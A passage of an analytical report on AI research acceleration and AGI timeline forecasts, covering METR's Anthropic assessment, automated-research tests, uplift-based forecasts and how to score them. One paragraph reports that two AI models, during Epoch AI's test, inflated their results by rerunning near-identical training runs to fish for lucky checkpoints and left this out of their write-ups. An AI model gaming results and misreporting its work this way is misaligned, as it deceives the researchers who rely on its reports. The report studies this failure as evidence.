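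METR's judgement still deserves some weight. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the judgement probably didn't just confirm the team's expectations. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything might not settle the disagreement.

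### Other readings of the published data

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast and 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, the same arithmetic implies that staff are about three times as productive, rather than seven.

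In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's faster progress may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than AI labour, and that OpenAI got the same benefit a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If AI labour had caused a further acceleration, one might expect progress at the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, but it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

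This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 well. METR also accepts that causes other than AI labour probably contributed in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what kept progress fast through 2026. A one-time change of method should make the trend line steeper but still straight, and strong feedback should make it curve upwards, but one year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell these apart reliably.

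The size of the models may also matter. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous writer refitted METR's published points, allowing for a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but the data also fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as one of the biggest causes. Another preferred an explanation listed in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

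Progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, since nearly every analysis of the published data suggests it has. The public evidence for the 80% share is much weaker, because that figure depends on METR's interpretation of evidence that nobody else can examine.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts METR's attribution and considers its implications for the feedback. A moderate gain in capability has brought a large increase in research labour, which means a large m in the model above. The pace of progress also doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips would cancel out almost any increase in labour. If algorithms are improving 2.6 times as fast, the 2.5-fold ceiling in the earlier example is already too low.

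Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit later, particularly if some new algorithms work only in larger training runs. Davidson therefore considers accelerating feedback more likely than before but far from inevitable. Even without such feedback, AI that did all the research would make progress two to three times as fast.

### OpenAI's research intern

By OpenAI's own measurements, the automated research intern it announced in September 2026 met a goal the company had set the previous autumn. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

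OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

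None of these figures measures progress directly. An agent can spend a day on code that nobody uses, and OpenAI gained chips over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The decline in requests for technical help is more informative. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues fix failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents were apparently solving problems that had previously taken two people's time.

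People still decide what to work on and which results to pursue. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these counts suggest, because the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. The "intern" claim is plausible because it describes AI that assists researchers rather than replacing them, and because agents increasingly succeed at the tasks researchers delegate.

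### Testing AI without human researchers

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could independently reinvent SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

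Neither model invented a method comparable to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and most of the idea seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. The full report, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), reports 2% for Fable 5, effectively no improvement.

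Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its records that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. If people have to check every result closely enough to catch this, they lose much of the time that AI saves them.

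Thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short of SDPO. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These failures are quite damaging to claims of full automation, because agents should be best at carrying out a known idea. But SDPO is a single successful invention. Most human ideas fail, so a team of people with the same 3,000 hours might well have found nothing either.

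In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research and had the original authors judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. A second model with different agent software failed in similar ways. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues recorded their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away a surprising result. But two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may prefer their own approach to a question they have spent months on.

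*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared seven public records of algorithmic progress in August and found no clear acceleration either. One was a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which AI's five credited contributions accounted for little of the total gain. Another was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. OpenAI's November proof lowered it by another 0.12, about 50 times as much, so a flat record can quickly become out of date. Companies may also be keeping their best training methods secret.

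### How both kinds of finding could be true

METR's estimate is for a company where people work with AI, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI working alone. Suppose choosing ideas and judging results used to take a tenth of a researcher's time, and AI made everything else almost instant. The researcher would get ten times as much done, yet the same AI might produce nothing useful by itself. A tenfold gain is impossible if the work AI can't speed up used to take more than a tenth of the time.

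A company can also benefit from AI that usually fails. If it tries 100 small changes to its training methods and five help, it needs only a reliable way to find those five. Much of the company's progress may come from such changes, or from building more practice tasks, rather than from inventions like SDPO. These gains would show up in AECI because it mostly reflects well-specified tasks. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better researchers than the ones Epoch AI tested.

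In the model at the start of this section, AI does all the work, so AI labour multiplies with every doubling. But as long as people have to choose the ideas, their time limits progress, and each improvement in AI adds less. Anthropic's progress could then stay at around twice its old rate until AI learns to judge research well, or slow down again as ideas get harder to find.

A randomised trial inside an AI company could settle much of this question. METR has already compared people using newer and older models on one small research task. A larger trial could give similar research teams equal numbers of chips for several months, with either the latest model or one from a year earlier. A third group would be AI working alone. Each group would try to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and independent testers would check the resulting methods on hidden tests and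 in a large training run.

If Lifland and colleagues are right about the 1.7-fold speed-up, and year-old models gave little help, teams with the latest model should improve algorithms about 2.6 times as fast as the others. A ratio near 1.3 would mean that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from something else, such as hiring or reinforcement learning. If AI working alone improved algorithms as fast as the teams did, human judgement would no longer be limiting progress. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models, on the same number of chips, would show whether research output was growing faster than ideas were getting harder to find.

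## Making a forecast and scoring it

Measurements of how much AI speeds up people's work can also help predict when AI will take over that work. The AI Futures Project used to base its predicted dates on METR's time horizons, but people disagreed about how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, and whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues instead gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work, in this case coding at AI companies.

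### A date from three numbers

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. The time left until the Automated Coder milestone, when the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than AI coding, is then:

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

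All three inputs involve considerable judgement. The estimate for today's uplift lies between the results of METR's repeat trial with open-source developers, whose raw data imply 1.04 to 1.2, and an April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of fourfold. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months, though adjusting for an unusually big jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The threshold of 20 is somewhat below the 32 produced by the AI Futures Project's full model.

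Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows:

| Input changed | New value | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift | 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| | 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| | 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| | 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Threshold | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
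| | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

For a given percentage change, the doubling time affects the forecast date most. Making it twice as long adds 21 months, while raising the threshold from 20 to 40 adds about five. But today's uplift is so uncertain that the date varies by 31 months across the range in the table. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the earlier Anthropic figure is a median among heavy users of its coding agent and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

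The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the forecasters then adjust its output by hand. Kokotajlo's median in August was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070. Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates to the uplift forecast, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited evidence, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method and said they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

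### From coding to the three outcomes

A company could automate its coding and still be some way from general intelligence, so a forecast of fast progress needs at least one more step. In February, Kokotajlo expected about a year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Work that needs judgement could take longer to automate, because developers have fewer ways to train models on it.

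A plateau needs a separate estimate. For two flat years to be visible by the end of 2030, progress would have to stop by the end of 2028. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb gives roughly a 20% to 50% chance of a break in the trend in the next two years, depending on when the trend began. Most breaks would only slow progress, for example by making horizons double every seven months again. If one break in six stopped progress, the chance of a plateau would be 3% to 8%.

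These illustrative forecasts combine the steps:

| | Cautious | Middle | Bullish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder by the end of 2028 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| General intelligence by the end of 2030, if so | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| General intelligence by the end of 2030, if not | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| **Fast progress** | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| **Plateau** | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| **Slow progress** | 70% | 53% | 23% |

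In the middle column, the chance of fast progress is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. The chance of slow progress is 100% minus the chances of the other two outcomes. If the middle forecaster became as doubtful as the cautious one about getting from coding to everything else, the chance of fast progress would fall to 22%, even with the same coding forecast.

All these figures, like the AI Futures Project's, apply only if nobody deliberately halts development. Someone who saw a 20% chance of a halt that prevented general intelligence before 2031 would lower the middle forecast of fast progress from 40% to 32%.

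### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The existing trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

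The January forecast now looks better than Cotra thought in March. Its 80th percentile was 40 hours, about the task length that METR estimated for the best models in its November update. The median was too low, but the revision may turn out to be too high.

Other forecasts missed by much more. The writer Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's predictions with events up to October:

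| Who predicted | What | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
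| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

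Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small gain, although it roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, just as a rise from 10% to 20% does.

Nearly all these missed forecasts were about checkable tasks or money. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

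### Forecasts that were too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario contains enough numerical predictions to be scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The group raised this estimate to 70–90% in August, but it had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

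One of the misses was partly due to faulty tasks in the benchmark. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. With those tasks included, even an excellent programmer would have struggled to reach 85%.

The title also misled many readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year and still think it will probably arrive later.

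Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double every 170 days. At that rate, horizons would reach about 16 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours using METR's revised figure for GPT-5. Models had reached about 40 hours, so Greenblatt had overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026.

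Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates only one of the five predictions it has settled as correct. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The anonymous site deliberately picks bold predictions, so its success rate doesn't apply to forecasters in general.

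The deadline for Anthropic's official forecast is close. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company defines this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Models have arguably reached that level at proving theorems, but the definition requires it in most disciplines.

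### Predictions of a stall

Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was "hitting a wall". GPT-4, released a year later, was a large advance on its predecessors. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. Models remained unreliable, as Marcus had predicted, but they kept improving.

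In late 2024, news reports described disappointing gains from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, and the index then began to rise two to three times as fast. The reports may still have been right about pretraining at the time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run since GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. People who concluded that AI as a whole would stall assumed that developers had nothing else to scale.

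GPT-5 set off a third round of pessimism in August 2025. Wiblin says the model was right on trend, but the public saw it as a flop. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said he expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. METR's estimated horizon more than tripled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

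These failures justify some scepticism about the next prediction of a stall, especially one based on a single disappointing model. But they don't rule out a stall, because progress could still stop after a series of wrong predictions.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Several quick extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone beyond Automated Coder, between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave an earlier median, February 2027, when they kept only the simulated runs that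 matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They could not establish why their model had been wrong.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development.

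Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030. His main argument is that models became extremely good at well-defined mathematics problems, and that AI research rewards this kind of skill even more. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company can profit from any change that makes training cheaper, even if nobody understands it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that testing a training method can occupy thousands of chips, while checking a proof takes little computation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks models lack basic learning abilities that people use in ordinary jobs.

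Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil said their main disagreement was whether AI could improve itself enormously with a fixed supply of chips and little new data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely within three years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
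|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
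| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The latest large survey is already out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the best models now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the rough conversion used earlier puts their 80% horizon at about eight hours already. All three groups expected an 80% horizon of three to four hours by December, and Todd says models had reached three hours in April.

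### Why informed people still disagree

Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters choose different milestones. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. Someone who shared that view and expected the first kind of AI in 2029 might answer 2029 or 2033, depending on which milestone they were asked about.

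Trust in trends also matters, because it determines how far a surprising report should change someone's mind. Suppose METR would report a large speed-up at Anthropic 80% of the time if AI had caused one, and 15% of the time if it had not. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance beforehand should raise that to 18%:

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 0.18

Someone who started at 20% should move to 57%. Both people have reasoned correctly from the same report but still disagree about whether the speed-up is real. The AI Futures Project ended up much higher than 18% because it also concluded that its August model was wrong.

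Agreement between forecasters can be misleading when they rely on the same evidence. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Five forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.8 are therefore equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Many of the people who shortened their forecasts in November cited METR's assessment, so a mistake in it would affect most of them at once.

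Forecasters also move their dates both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2029 in early 2022, 2027 by December 2022, and 2028 in February 2025. His median for Automated Coder was late 2029 in January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April, and by August it was November 2027. Much of the April change came from new METR data, but Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought Automated Coder would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

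It makes sense to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a test can show whether forecasters do this too much. If someone starts with a probability p and updates correctly, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p). For a starting forecast of 30%, the limit is 0.21. Moving from 30% to 70% adds 0.16, and moving back to 30% brings the total to 0.32. One person could make both changes for good reasons, but a group whose members regularly did so would be overreacting to news.

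It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* did this in April, listing a clearly faster-than-exponential METR trend, solid uplift studies, and AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers.

### Scoring a forecast

A simple method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster for the distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

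score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

Each p is the probability given to one outcome. Each o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. If progress turns out to be slow, the middle forecaster scores (0.40 − 0)² + (0.53 − 1)² + (0.07 − 0)², or 0.39. The full results are:

| Forecast (fast / slow / plateau) | If fast | If slow | If plateau |
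|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (15 / 70 / 15) | 1.24 | 0.14 | 1.24 |
| Middle (40 / 53 / 7) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.31 |
| Bullish (75 / 23 / 2) | 0.12 | 1.16 | 1.58 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the middle forecaster reports those probabilities, their expected score is 0.55. If they claimed to be certain of slow progress, they would have a 53% chance of a perfect score and a 47% chance of scoring 2, for an expected score of 0.94.

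It is less good at rewarding people who take an unlikely outcome seriously. The cautious forecaster gives a plateau twice the probability that the middle forecaster does, but if a plateau occurs, they score 1.24 and 1.31. A logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that happened, separates them more clearly, at 1.9 and 2.7, and gives the bullish forecaster 3.9. The logarithmic score is probably better for judging predictions of a stall, though its penalty is infinite for anyone who gave the actual outcome zero probability.

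One result in 2030 would reveal little about who forecasts well, so forecasters also need many questions with earlier deadlines. The wording of each question matters as much as the probability assigned to it. *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 85% chance that a model would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. If the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the squared error is 0.02 if it happened and 0.72 if it didn't, and lower is better. But with so many faulty tasks in the benchmark, a score above 90% could owe a lot to leaked answers, so a forecaster could score well and still be wrong about coding ability.

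The disagreements of November 2026 should yield some useful evidence within a year or so. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and another gives 15%. If it arrives, the odds that the first person understands AI progress better rise fourfold. If it doesn't, they fall by about half. The two would need to agree beforehand on who decides whether the milestone has been met. Erdil's prediction that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed is easier to check, by timing a robot as it folds shirts.
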